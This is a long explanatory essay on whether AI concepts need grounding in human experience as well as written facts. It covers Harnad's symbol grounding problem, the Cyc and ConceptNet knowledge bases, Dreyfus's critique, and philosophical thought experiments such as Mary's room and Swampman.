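# Grounding machine concepts in human experience rather than facts alone

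## What would it mean to give a machine experience rather than facts?

Engineers have given artificial intelligence (AI) systems much of their knowledge in words, either as facts and rules written for them or as large collections of text in which a program finds patterns. Some researchers think that words leave out part of what people understand and value. They propose giving machines experience as well, including how things look, feel and taste, memories of particular events, the consequences of actions, and perhaps even bodily needs such as hunger. The idea draws on philosophy, psychology and robotics, and its supporters mean quite different things by it.

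Two imaginary systems represent the word "apple" differently. The first stores only sentences, such as "apples are edible", "apples grow on trees" and "an apple is a fruit". The second stores the same sentences along with pictures of apples from many angles, measurements of their sweetness and crunch, and records of what happened when people dropped them (a thud, a short roll, a brown bruise by the next day). To answer whether an apple would roll off a sloping table, the first system needs a stored statement about it or rules from which to derive one. The second can also use the apple's shape and some past cases.

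*Post-Embodied AI* (2004), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, also uses the apple to draw this contrast. Goertzel writes that a system without sensors or moving parts can define "apple" only by its relations to other words and to things like database records. In a system that can see, taste and throw apples, the word also attaches to patterns that hardly anyone puts into language, such as the usual curvature of the stems or how bitter apples have tasted at each stage of ripeness. Goertzel concedes that one could in principle write all of this down as facts, but people hold most of it implicitly and can state it only with great effort.

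### Facts, episodes and skills

A concept lets a person treat many different things as one kind. The concept of an apple combines what someone has learned from many encounters with apples, so that they can recognise a new one, expect it to be crisp, and talk about apples when none are present. Some of this knowledge is declarative, meaning that it is stated as facts or rules, such as "apples are edible". A knowledge base is a store of such statements, in logic or simple language, that a program can search and reason over. The best-known example is Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense in formal logic.

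Knowing a fact, remembering an episode and having a skill are different kinds of knowledge. A woman may know that apples float without ever having seen one in water. She may also remember the cold water up her nose when she bobbed for apples at seven. And she may be able to peel an apple in a single strip without being able to explain how. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* gives driving a car as an example of knowledge that is hard to put into words. Not everyone accepts that these kinds of knowledge have separate roots. *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge* supports grounded cognition, the view that even abstract thinking reuses the brain systems for perceiving and acting.

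Bing Liu's *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes episodes from general facts in its model of how a mind stores the world. Each record of a single instance links a scene, the feeling it caused and the time. Any of the three may be missing, as when someone feels sad one morning for no particular reason. The mind generalises from these instances to classes, such as dogs or eating. When a person reads that a stranger put a cake on a dining table, "cake" connects only to cakes in general, because the reader has no memory of that cake, whereas a sentence about the reader's own birthday connects to a particular scene.

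Liu's model is a framework for analysis and does not establish that a machine needs both levels. It does show that a machine with only facts would lack the instances from which people draw many of their generalisations. Skills fit the model less well. It can include records of actions, but a program could hold a thousand recordings of people peeling apples and still be unable to peel one.

### The symbol grounding problem

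Much of the case for experience goes back to an argument by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was replying to the theory that the mind is a symbol system, roughly a program that combines tokens according to explicit rules. The rules apply only to the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. A human observer can read one token as "horse" and another as "apple", but the program would run the same way if nobody did. Harnad asked how the interpretation could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

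Harnad illustrated the problem with a dictionary. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds other strings, looks those up in turn, and never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad thought this difficult, though perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists do something similar with ancient languages. But cryptologists already have a first language and know a good deal about the world, so he then supposed that the learner had to acquire Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. He thought this could not be done, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in much the same position. He added in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, which is why his 1990 argument still comes up in discussions of programs that learn from enormous amounts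 of text.

Grounding means connecting a symbol or concept to something other than more symbols, such as perception, action or feeling. Harnad sketched how this might work for "horse". The senses first produce what he called iconic representations, which are internal copies of the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. A person can compare these copies to judge how alike two horses are, but the copies cannot settle whether an animal is a horse or a mule, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. A learning process therefore has to filter them down to the features that reliably separate horses from things people might confuse with them, and Harnad suggested that neural networks could do this. The name "horse" is then attached to this filtered representation. Once "stripes" is grounded in the same way, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and a person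 who has never seen a zebra could in principle recognise one from that description.

On this account, people need direct experience only for a base vocabulary and can learn other words from definitions. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, describes how he and his co-workers estimated the size of that base. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. In "An apple is a round, red fruit", for example, arrows run to "apple" from "round", "red" and "fruit". They then looked for the smallest set of words from which definitions can reach all the others. Mathematicians call this a minimum feedback vertex set, the smallest set of points whose removal leaves no closed loops in the network. It contained about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, all of them within a core of roughly a tenth of the dictionary.

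A thousand words is encouragingly few for anyone hoping to give a machine experience. But the figure comes from studying circular definitions in dictionaries, and it is weak evidence of how much a definition conveys. Harnad calls definitions approximate, and a definition such as "round, red fruit" fits more than one thing, including a ripe tomato.

He also wrote in 1990 that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who want to model the mind, a limit that later discussions often overlook. An engineer who can get all the desired performance from symbols alone has no reason to require that they mean anything to the machine. He thought grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, but that prediction does not follow from the dictionary example and has to be tested.

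The word "grounding" has other uses. Chatbot developers often use it to mean that an answer rests on a reliable, up-to-date document, which Liu calls source grounding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes among grounding through the senses and bodily action, grounding through dependable channels of information, and the grounding that speakers gain by giving one another reasons and answering for what they say. A program connected to a thermometer has a dependable channel of information about temperature but no bodily experience of cold.

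### Three meanings of "experience"

"Experience" is at least as ambiguous. In some proposals it means a record or description of human experience that a machine can use, which I will call represented experience. Singh and Barry (2003), in *Collecting commonsense experiences*, described a website where volunteers could tell and explain stories about everyday events. An earlier project of theirs had gathered mostly plain assertions. For his doctoral dissertation, *Toward digitizing the human experience*, Weltman (2013) built software that lets people without technical expertise assemble an "experience" from comic-strip frames. In both projects the experiences are people's, not the machine's. Implanting means putting such material into a system directly, without the system having lived through anything.

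In other work, "experience" means what a machine learns by acting in a real or simulated world and observing the results. David Silver and Richard Sutton, researchers known for their work on learning by trial and error, use the word this way. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes their definition, "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment". A robot that learns how hard to grip apples by dropping some has experience in this sense. That experience may have little in common with a human being's, since a robot without chemical sensors will learn nothing about how apples taste.

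The third meaning is felt experience, or consciousness, such as what it is like to taste an apple. Harnad distinguishes this from grounding. In *Language Writ Large*, he tells GPT-4, the chatbot he is talking with, that it lacks both a sensory connection to the world and feeling. He argues that even if a robot could say and do everything people can, and an all-knowing deity confirmed that it felt something, nobody would yet know how or why it did.

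Evidence about one of these meanings is not evidence about the others. For example, a widow who writes about her grief in a diary is recording an experience she felt. A program that learns from the diary has gained the record, but that does not establish whether it has gained anything else.

Represented experience also comes in static and dynamic forms. Static experience captures the look, feel, taste or emotional tone of something at one moment, such as the sourness of a bite of green apple and the wince that goes with it. Dynamic experience captures events over time, with actions, changes, intentions and consequences. For example, a boy reaches for an apple on a high shelf because he is hungry, knocks it to the floor, and hides it when he sees the bruise. Weltman's comic strips are dynamic, since each frame shows a small action and its effects, and the user annotates the characters' intentions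 and the state of the objects. A static record cannot easily stand in for a dynamic one, since nobody can tell from a photograph of a bruised apple whether it fell or someone threw it.

### Language models, embeddings and fine-tuning

Many recent experiments on these questions use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections, that engineers train to predict text. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* reports the complaint that such models learn from text alone and have no access to the physical and social settings in which people use language. This complaint fits some models better than others, because engineers also train many of them on images, people's feedback and practical tasks.

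An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, image or concept inside a model. Training tends to give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts, so "apple" is closer to "pear" than to "parliament". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that such patterns among words track patterns among things in the world and could therefore give the words meaning. However, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes disagreement among researchers about whether text can supply grounding at all.

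Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A researcher can use it to compare the effects of facts and stories directly, by fine-tuning one copy of a model on facts about kitchens and another on stories of people cooking, then giving both copies the same test.

### Claims to test separately

"Machines need experience" bundles together several claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

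The most modest claim is that experience improves understanding. Testing it requires deciding what counts as understanding. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree that behaviour can reveal. For Goertzel, it isn't enough for a system to tell apples from other things; it should also draw useful conclusions about apples and use them as a metaphor for other things, about as fluidly as a person does. Harnad, by contrast, says that GPT-4 lacks grounding completely, however well it performs. Experiments can show whether experience raises test scores, but they can't settle this disagreement, which is about what the word "understanding" should cover.

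The claim that experience gives a machine *values* is much bolder. A person who knows how a burn feels can use that knowledge to comfort someone or to torture them. A machine might predict human suffering with great accuracy and do nothing to prevent it. Evidence for this claim must therefore come from what the machine chooses, since tests of comprehension cannot support it.

People also disagree about whether experience is necessary or only useful. Goertzel calls a body "valuable but not necessary" for a mind and expects that teaching a machine through conversation alone would work, but painfully slowly. Harnad thinks that no amount of words could ground a system that starts with only words. Experiments in which experience helps a model are compatible with both positions. A machine that understood as well as people do without any experience would refute the claim that experience is necessary,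 but experience might still be the more efficient way to reach that understanding.

Finally, embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. A program with no body can still receive records of what people saw and did, so a machine can be given experience without embodiment. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) reports a debate about embodiment at a Santa Fe Institute workshop. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed to patients under drugs that block the signals from nerves to muscles, who cannot move but stay conscious, with their thinking largely intact. Another participant mentioned people with locked-in syndrome, an almost total paralysis, who have written whole books by blinking. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi answered that such cases do not rule out that thoughts depend partly on the outside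 world to be about anything.

All of these patients had moved about for years before they lost the ability. Their cases are good evidence that thinking can continue without movement, but almost no evidence about whether a mind could develop without it. The question of development is different for a machine, because its builders might be able to implant what other beings learned through their bodies instead of putting it through a childhood.

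## Why might facts not be enough?

The most direct way to test whether facts are enough is to write down a great many of them and see what a program can do with them. Several groups have tried this and found that people know too much, in too fine detail, for anyone to put it all into sentences. This is the practical argument for grounding concepts in experience. Philosophers have added an argument in principle, that some knowledge could not be put into sentences even if people had unlimited time to write. Better ways of collecting facts would weaken only the practical argument.

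### Writing down common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984, after years of building programs that did well on narrow problems and failed when anything unexpected came up. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, he recalled asking about half a dozen well-known researchers how many rules a machine would need to cover what strangers expect one another to know. They all arrived at about a million. One worked from how fast a child can fix things in long-term memory, another from the vocabulary of a fluent speaker, and another from the statements needed to represent a short encyclopaedia article on grebes, a kind of water bird. The agreement was misleading, because Cyc turned out to need tens of millions. (The memory estimate should have been a warning. Lenat remembered its rate as perhaps one item every thirty seconds,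 and at that rate a ten-year-old would have stored about seven million items in waking hours alone.)

Cyc's staff write each statement by hand in a formal language, CycL, and the program derives consequences from the statements mechanically. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a small case. Someone sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The staff have already supplied general rules, including that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that the achievements of people you love make you happy, and that happiness makes you smile. In logic, the rule about love looks like this:

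∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y))

In words, every person who is a parent loves their children. To prove that the parent is smiling, the program assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. Since the program takes everything else as given, the assumption must be false. The steps also serve as an explanation that a user can read and check.

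The conclusion is only probable, since some parents don't love their children and some happy people don't smile. Cyc's rules hold by default, so they can have exceptions, and those exceptions can have exceptions. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, divides the statements into contexts and gave up on making the whole collection consistent. For example, the rule that the dead stay dead holds in the context of ordinary life but not in the context of Road Runner cartoons, where the coyote returns in the next scene.

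Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, reported that Cyc held over 1.6 million facts about more than 118,000 concepts as of 2003. Twenty years later, Lenat and Marcus described tens of millions of hand-written statements and 2,000 person-years of work.

Push Singh thought the public could do much of this work faster. In 2000 he launched Open Mind Common Sense, which asked volunteers for plain English sentences that "even a child could understand". Some activities had blanks to fill in, such as what a hammer is for. Others showed a very short story, in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor, and asked people to add whatever a reader would need to know. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) reports that about 8,000 people had supplied some 400,000 items. Plans and routines made up 14% of them, causes and functions 12%, and locations 10%. A third fitted none of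 Singh's sorting patterns, which suggests that common sense is more varied than its collectors expected.

By 2004 the site had over 700,000 sentences from more than 14,000 contributors. Liu and Singh wrote software that turned the sentences into ConceptNet, a network of 300,000 short English phrases, such as "drink coffee", connected by 1.6 million links. Each link is one of twenty kinds of relation, such as "is used for" or "has the effect of". About 1.25 million of the links record only that two ideas go together, which leaves roughly 350,000 with a more specific meaning. Liu and Singh warn against comparing such totals across projects, because a link in ConceptNet and a rule in Cyc are different things.

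Facts of this kind can even help a program infer feelings. Liu and Singh give the example "I got fired today", which contains no emotion word. A program using ConceptNet can follow links from losing a job to having no money, and then to needing to pay for food and shelter, and infer that the speaker is probably upset. The program can do this without having experienced unemployment, although the people who typed in the sentences ConceptNet was built from may have.

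None of these projects gave a machine the common sense of an ordinary adult, but it is hard to tell how much of that failure came from relying on facts. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp and suggests that its closed, proprietary design, which few outsiders could build on or test, may be partly responsible.

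### The trouble with "in" and "gave"

In 2004 Cyc held well over a million statements and surpassed most adults on subjects like geography and weights and measures, but Goertzel judged that it knew far less than a small child. For example, Cyc distinguished 14 kinds of "in" and gave each a logical definition, but he thought that none of them captured the ordinary meaning. Coffee is in a cup, and so is a spoon with most of its handle sticking out. A crack can also be in the cup, though it takes up no room there. Engineers can add more definitions, but a person who meets a new case does not seem to consult a longer list. On Goertzel's account, definitions like Cyc's are the top of a pyramid, with looser patterns below them and thousands of remembered cases of one thing being in another at the bottom. Any of those cases may determine whether a person counts a new one as "in".

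His other example is the sentence "Ben gave Izabela the ball". A machine should conclude that Izabela now has the ball, so an engineer adds a rule:

If X gives Y to Z, then soon afterwards Z has Y.

It should also conclude that Ben no longer has it. But that doesn't follow from giving as such, because if Ben gives Izabela a cold, he may well still have the cold, and a woman who gives her husband a child still has the child. So the engineer adds another rule:

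If X gives Y to Z, and Y is a solid physical object, then soon afterwards Z has Y and X does not.

Goertzel calls even this an overgeneralisation. He gives no counterexample, but they are easy to find. A man who buys a piano for the living room and gives it to his wife still has a piano in his living room. A rule about shared households could cover this case, but it would need exceptions for couples who are separating.

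Anyone can state such an exception once it has come to mind, but it is hard to think of them all in advance. As with apples, Goertzel's argument is about the effort of writing everything down. The experience he has in mind is a machine's own interaction with a world, but a large collection of labelled films of people handing things to each other would supply many of the same cases.

### Lenat's defence

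Lenat's answer was that people writing rules should generalise. Among 10,000 common kinds of living things, there are on the order of a hundred million pairs like mouse and moose, where Cyc needs a way to conclude that no member of one kind belongs to the other. Instead of writing a rule for each pair, Cyc's staff gave it the standard biological classification and a single rule for assuming that two groups do not overlap unless one falls under the other. Lenat and Marcus credit such generalisations with reducing the job from a trillion hours of work to a few million. They add that even one step of reasoning from Cyc's rules could yield tens of billions more conclusions, so the number of rules understates what the program can work out.

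This answer works well for mice and moose because biologists had already sorted animals into groups that do not overlap, but nobody has produced a comparable classification of giving, or of the ways something can be in a cup.

Lenat also denied that the collection had to be complete. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he compared it to priming a pump: once Cyc held enough, it could learn the rest by reading, asking questions and running experiments, whether the rest was "the final 2%" or "the final 99%". Such a wide range makes the claim hard to test. The claim also implicitly brings in experience, since a program that runs experiments is learning from its own interaction. Lenat and Marcus also allow, in brackets, that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, which concedes both sensory content and skill to the other side.

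### Relevance, bodies and needs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that rule-writers had misunderstood the problem. *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, the notes of his 1998 lecture, uses a story that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had tried to make a program understand. Janet is thinking of buying Jack a kite for his birthday, and Penny objects that Jack already has one, saying, "He will make you take it back." A four-year-old realises that "it" means the new kite, although Jack's old kite is the last one mentioned. The program might need a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule would need exceptions for marbles, cookies and dollar bills, and those exceptions would fail if someone already had too many marbles or the cookie was gigantic. It is also unclear where such a rule belongs, as it is not especially about birthdays, presents or kites.

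Dreyfus (1992) argues in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that giving a program more facts could make it worse at understanding. To understand a remark, the program must find the few relevant facts among millions of irrelevant ones, and its search slows down as the collection grows. People, by contrast, recall relevant details more easily the more they know about a friend or a trade. Lenat proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use, but Dreyfus objected that this would only give the program more facts whose relevance it had to determine.

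Cyc's later history gives some support to both men. Its engineers made it fast by writing over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules for tasks such as working out which places lie within others or balancing chemical equations. Lenat and Marcus report that it can produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds. The general-purpose theorem prover, which could in principle have tackled any question, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off. When Cyc was too slow in a new field, they showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such a cumbersome route. This worked, but the team had to rely on people's sense of what was relevant in each field.

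People's sense of what matters may come from their bodies and needs, which Dreyfus (1972) discusses in chapters of *What Computers Can't Do*. Anthony Oettinger, a computer scientist who wrote the preface, took the book to imply that computers are limited less by having no mind than by having no body. People notice what matters to them without first taking in neutral facts and sorting through them. A thirsty hiker sees a stream at once but may never notice what kind of rock it runs over. Dreyfus found the same dependence on bodies and needs in one of Lenat's own examples, in which a girl sees a dog in a window and "wanted it". If the sentence had continued "she pressed her nose up against it", the second "it" would be the window. Readers seem to get this right by imagining themselves on the pavement, wanting the dog but stopped by the glass.

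Lenat replied that Cyc could describe perception, emotion and movement in enough detail to reason about people who have them. In a television debate, his side also cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, could not use her hands to read braille, and had acquired her common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had feelings, a body that moved through the world, and a lifetime of dealing with people, all of which may have helped her make sense of the books. The same answer applies to Goertzel's example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. He thought that touch, together with hunger, thirst and pain, gave her most of the ordinary human picture of the world, and he said he would rather build a robot with skin all over than one with a camera. The two women are evidence that a person can make sense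 of the world without sight and, in Madeleine's case, without skilled use of the hands, but both had bodies, so their cases are not evidence about a mind without one.

Dreyfus takes an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied a society in which people constantly exchange gifts. Handing back an identical object at once is an insult there, because it amounts to refusing the gift. A return gift has to be different and come later. Members of the society feel when the time is right, and the most skilful can invent a new kind of gift that everyone afterwards recognises as exactly right. Bourdieu put the rule for return gifts into words, and learning it would help a visitor a great deal. But the rule does not specify how long to wait, and probably no rule could do so for every case.

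Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not produce general intelligence on their own. His stronger claim, that relevance depends on having a body and needs like ours, has not held up as well. Language models now easily follow stories like the one about the kite, though they don't get hungry or have birthdays. They learned from text written by people who do, so what they pick up about relevance may still come from human needs. But a machine evidently doesn't have to share those needs to follow what matters to someone who has them.

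### Goertzel's compromise

Goertzel wanted to use facts and experience together. One could tell a machine that when X gives Y to Z, Z then has Y, and let it learn from watching people that someone who gives away a ball no longer has it, while someone who gives another person a cold still does. This should be easier than learning about giving from scratch, because the machine only has to amend a pattern it already has. Similarly, it could start with Cyc's 14 senses of "in" and adjust them as it looked at cups and talked with people about what it saw. Goertzel thought the exact split between what the machine is told and what it learns was unimportant, as long as each could be used to correct the other. He called the approach post-embodied, because the machine would have a body but would also have knowledge that didn't come from bodily experience.

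Goertzel admitted a serious difficulty in getting the two kinds of knowledge to match. He had already met a mild form of it in Novamente, the AI system he was building. Novamente could translate both English sentences and statements from Cyc into its internal format, but the results were structured so differently that connecting them took a good deal of reasoning. Entering the rule about giving in simple English worked better, because the rule then had the same form as the sentence about Ben and Izabela. He would therefore have preferred a plain-English version of Cyc to Cyc itself.

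Matching words with perceptions is harder for a machine that is given experience after it already has facts than it is for a child. A child learns to talk while handling things, so the understanding of "give" grows out of scenes of giving, and the two fit together almost automatically. A machine that receives its sentences from one source and its scenes from another might hold an excellent rule about giving and a thousand recordings of people handing over balls, and never connect them. Goertzel believed that Novamente's design would handle this problem and wrote that the next few years would show whether he was right. At the time, the system was about half finished and the project to give it a simulated body was a month old, so his essay describes a plan without results.

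### Skills and tacit knowledge

The number of facts is one problem. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, raised another in a 1945 lecture, where he argued that knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing that something is true. He described a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent might memorise them all and still play badly, because he would also have to see when each one applied. Another maxim about when to apply them wouldn't solve this, because he would have to see when that one applied too. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another, and nobody could ever start.

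Dreyfus's objection to knowledge about knowledge has the same form. But a computer can escape the regress because its circuits carry out instructions without looking anything up. Ryle's argument shows that some ability must underlie the stored facts, but not how much. To play chess, a computer turned out to need very little of the ability a human player has. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by combining programmed ways of scoring positions with an enormous search. Eight months later, in the 1998 lecture, Dreyfus described five stages from novice to expert and held that experts no longer follow rules at all. In his account, a grandmaster looks at the board and sees the move, and asking such a person for rules yields only a beginner's version of the skill. That may well be true of people, though Deep Blue won by a different method.

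The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit knowledge" to what people know but cannot put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a familiar face among a thousand without being able to explain how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) discusses how cyclists stay upright. When the bicycle starts to tip, the rider turns towards the side it is falling to. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off.

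Unlike a human cyclist, a robot with a tilt sensor and a fast processor could use a formula of that kind to steer, so knowledge that is tacit for a person need not be tacit for a machine. Polanyi's observation is therefore a much bigger problem for projects that ask people what they know, as Cyc and Open Mind Common Sense did, than for projects that record what people do. A film of a cyclist, together with measurements from the handlebars, contains information that the cyclist could not have given in an interview.

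Some philosophers deny that know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's view that knowing how to do something is knowing that a particular method is a way to do it. They add that one must know this under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means in a form one could act on. So even if all skills are knowledge of facts in this sense, typing the fact into a knowledge base does not supply the practical form.

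### Mary and the colour red

All these arguments concern understanding and skill, and we can test them by seeing what a machine can do. In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a famous thought experiment about felt experience instead. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying colour vision through a black-and-white screen. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes and call them red. Then she leaves the room and sees colour for herself. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that some information is not physical, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.

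In a survey that the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, 82% of respondents shared the intuition behind the argument, that Mary could not know in her room what it is like to see red. The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed. He argued that if Mary knew everything physical, nobody could fool her with a blue banana on her release, because she would know how her brain ought to respond to yellow. His claim is hard to judge, since no one has known anything close to all the physical facts about colour vision.

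Even before she leaves, Mary can predict what people will call red, which tomatoes they will buy, and which colours they will find soothing. In an older example from the same encyclopedia article, Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who has no feelings of compassion or piety but can predict everything people will do and say at a ceremony commemorating an armistice. The Martian lacks only the imagery and empathy that come from familiarity with such feelings. If Feigl and Jackson are right, a machine with enough facts might still lack something real, and no test of its predictions would reveal the gap. Their examples give no reason to expect the machine to perform worse. But they assume a complete set of facts, which no engineer has, and when the facts are incomplete, experience could still improve performance.

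### Could someone have the ability without the experience?

David Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, accepted that Mary gains something, but argued that she gains abilities rather than a fact. On his view, knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember it, imagine it, and recognise it when it comes again. No lesson in the black-and-white room would have given Mary these abilities, just as no lecture on cycling teaches a person to ride. Her gain therefore does not refute physicalism, since she already had all the facts.

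Lewis also thought that having an experience is the only practical way to learn what it is like, but probably not the only possible way. This matters for the idea of implanting experience, because the experience makes some change in a person, and a sufficiently precise neurosurgeon might in principle make the same change without it. Jackson later agreed, after giving up his own argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he writes that seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains our knowledge of what red is like when we are not looking at it. A false trace would work as well, so he concluded that it was a mistake to hold that only people who have seen red can know what it is like.

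So two opponents in this debate ended up agreeing that the experience itself may be dispensable. This gives the case for implanting only limited support, because Lewis's surgeon operates on a brain that can already see and feel, and leaves it in the state that seeing red would have produced. A description of red in a database is closer to the lessons that Lewis thought useless for this purpose. A camera and some software can recognise red tomatoes, but Mary could have done that in her room with a device for measuring wavelengths. Lewis meant the ability to recognise the *experience* of red, which a machine cannot do if it has no experiences.

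Lewis's account also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by Earl Conee in which Martha is very good at imagining shades between ones she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between two reds she knows. She can now imagine it, but until she does, it seems that she doesn't know what it looks like. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that Mary must know what red is like in order to gain the abilities, so that knowledge cannot consist in them. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that many critics have misread Lewis, who never claimed that abilities are all Mary acquires. Conee's example is awkward for Lewis but useful to engineers, because a description and two past experiences give Martha most of what she needs for a new one. As with Harnad's zebra, some of the ingredients must come from a source other than words.

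Another variation on Mary illustrates Goertzel's matching problem. Martine Nida-Rümelin's character Marianna leaves her black-and-white room for one with abstract paintings and coloured furniture, but no sky, bananas or anything else whose colour she has read about. She now knows what blue looks like. But if someone shows her four coloured slides, she cannot tell which one matches the sky, and she might guess the red one. She has both the facts and the experience but lacks the connection between them. A machine that received sensory records with no link to what it already knew about the world would be in a similar position, whether or not it felt anything.

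### Experiences that change people

The philosopher L. A. Paul extended Mary's predicament to ordinary life in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, such as what durian, a pungent Asian fruit, tastes like. Others also change what a person cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. In Paul's view, a woman deciding whether to become a mother cannot choose the way people usually advise, by imagining what it would be like and weighing that against staying childless. She does not know what having her own child will be like, and having one may change her preferences so much that it is unclear whether she should go by her present preferences or her future ones.

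Paul argues that asking other mothers, or looking up how satisfied people are after having children, would not tell a woman what having a child would be like for her, and that it would be strange to let averages overrule her own point of view in such a personal choice. Paul's argument depends on felt experience, as Jackson's does, but it ends in a practical conclusion about how to choose. It supports giving machines experience less than it might seem to, because a machine with a million parents' accounts might predict the woman's later satisfaction better than she can, without knowing what parenthood is like. But the mother in Paul's example also comes to want different things, which no gain in knowledge would explain. Whether records of such experiences could change a machine's preferences is a separate question from whether they would inform it.

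### Swampman

Lewis and Jackson both suggest that what counts is the state a mind is in, however it got there. Donald Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), imagined a case that seems to show the opposite. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends by name, and sits down to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. Yet Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the word "house", because he did not learn it through contact with houses.

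A theory that ties meaning to history could accept implanted states, even though the machine did not live through the events, as long as their history runs through a person. Swampman's brain matches the world only by accident. A record of someone biting into an apple, however, comes from an apple, by way of a person and perhaps a camera, and an engineer puts it into the machine because of that origin. People often rely on similar chains. A student can talk about Aristotle because speakers have passed down his name from people who met him.

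Davidson's example is more persuasive about memories of particular events. If Jackson is right about false traces, Swampman may know what cold water up the nose is like, but he cannot remember bobbing for apples at seven, because he was never seven. Likewise, a machine implanted with a woman's memory of bobbing for apples would have information about her childhood without having had a childhood itself. If it took the memory for its own, it would be mistaken about its past, even if everything it had learned about apples and cold water was correct.

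Many philosophers reject Davidson's verdict, arguing that someone who can discuss a house, find its front door and repair its roof understands the word "house" as well as anyone. No experiment could settle the disagreement, since Swampman passes every test by design. Davidson's argument is about meaning and leaves open whether Swampman feels anything. For a builder who cares only about what a machine can do, Swampman is encouraging, because he has all of Davidson's skills without any practice. But the lightning happened to reproduce every detail of Davidson, and engineers would have to do the same deliberately or find out which details matter.

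## How far do human concepts depend on bodily experience?

An engineer who cannot copy a whole brain needs to know which parts of a person's experience matter to their concepts. Suppose a woman hears the word "kick". She may understand it by partly reactivating the brain activity involved in kicking. Or she may have learned the word by kicking things as a child and now store its meaning in a form unrelated to moving her legs. In the second case, experience was how she acquired the concept, and there might be other ways to acquire it.

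"Experience" here means what people have perceived, done and felt in their own lives. The experiments measure brain activity, reaction times and answers to questions, so they reveal little about consciousness.

### Thinking as partial re-enactment

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) worked out in detail how thinking might reuse perception. When someone looks at a car, neurons in the visual parts of the brain respond to its edges, colours and shapes. The person attends to only some parts of the car, perhaps a wheel and then a door, and the brain records which neurons were active for each part. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol. It isn't a picture of the whole scene, and the person need not be conscious of it.

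As the person walks round the car and gets in, the brain adds more records and arranges them by position, so the person can later anticipate how the car will look from behind. It arranges records of events, such as pressing the pedal, hearing the engine roar and feeling a little excited, by time. After many cars, these records form an organised store. The store and the ability to draw on it make up what Barsalou calls a simulator. Thinking about cars means running the simulator, which reactivates some of the records in the brain areas that first responded to cars. Each run gives a different result, always incomplete and sometimes wrong. On this theory, the concept of a car is the simulator, and a person counts a new object as a car if the simulator can produce a good enough match for it.

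Perceptual symbols differ from mental photographs because attention has already separated shape from colour, texture and position. A photograph of a picnic records the light from every point in the scene but does not mark anything in it as a watermelon. The separation also allows perceptual symbols to combine, so that a person can form the concept of a snowball from those of snow and a ball, which cannot be done by combining a photograph of each. A machine with a million hours of film would still need some equivalent of attention to separate these features.

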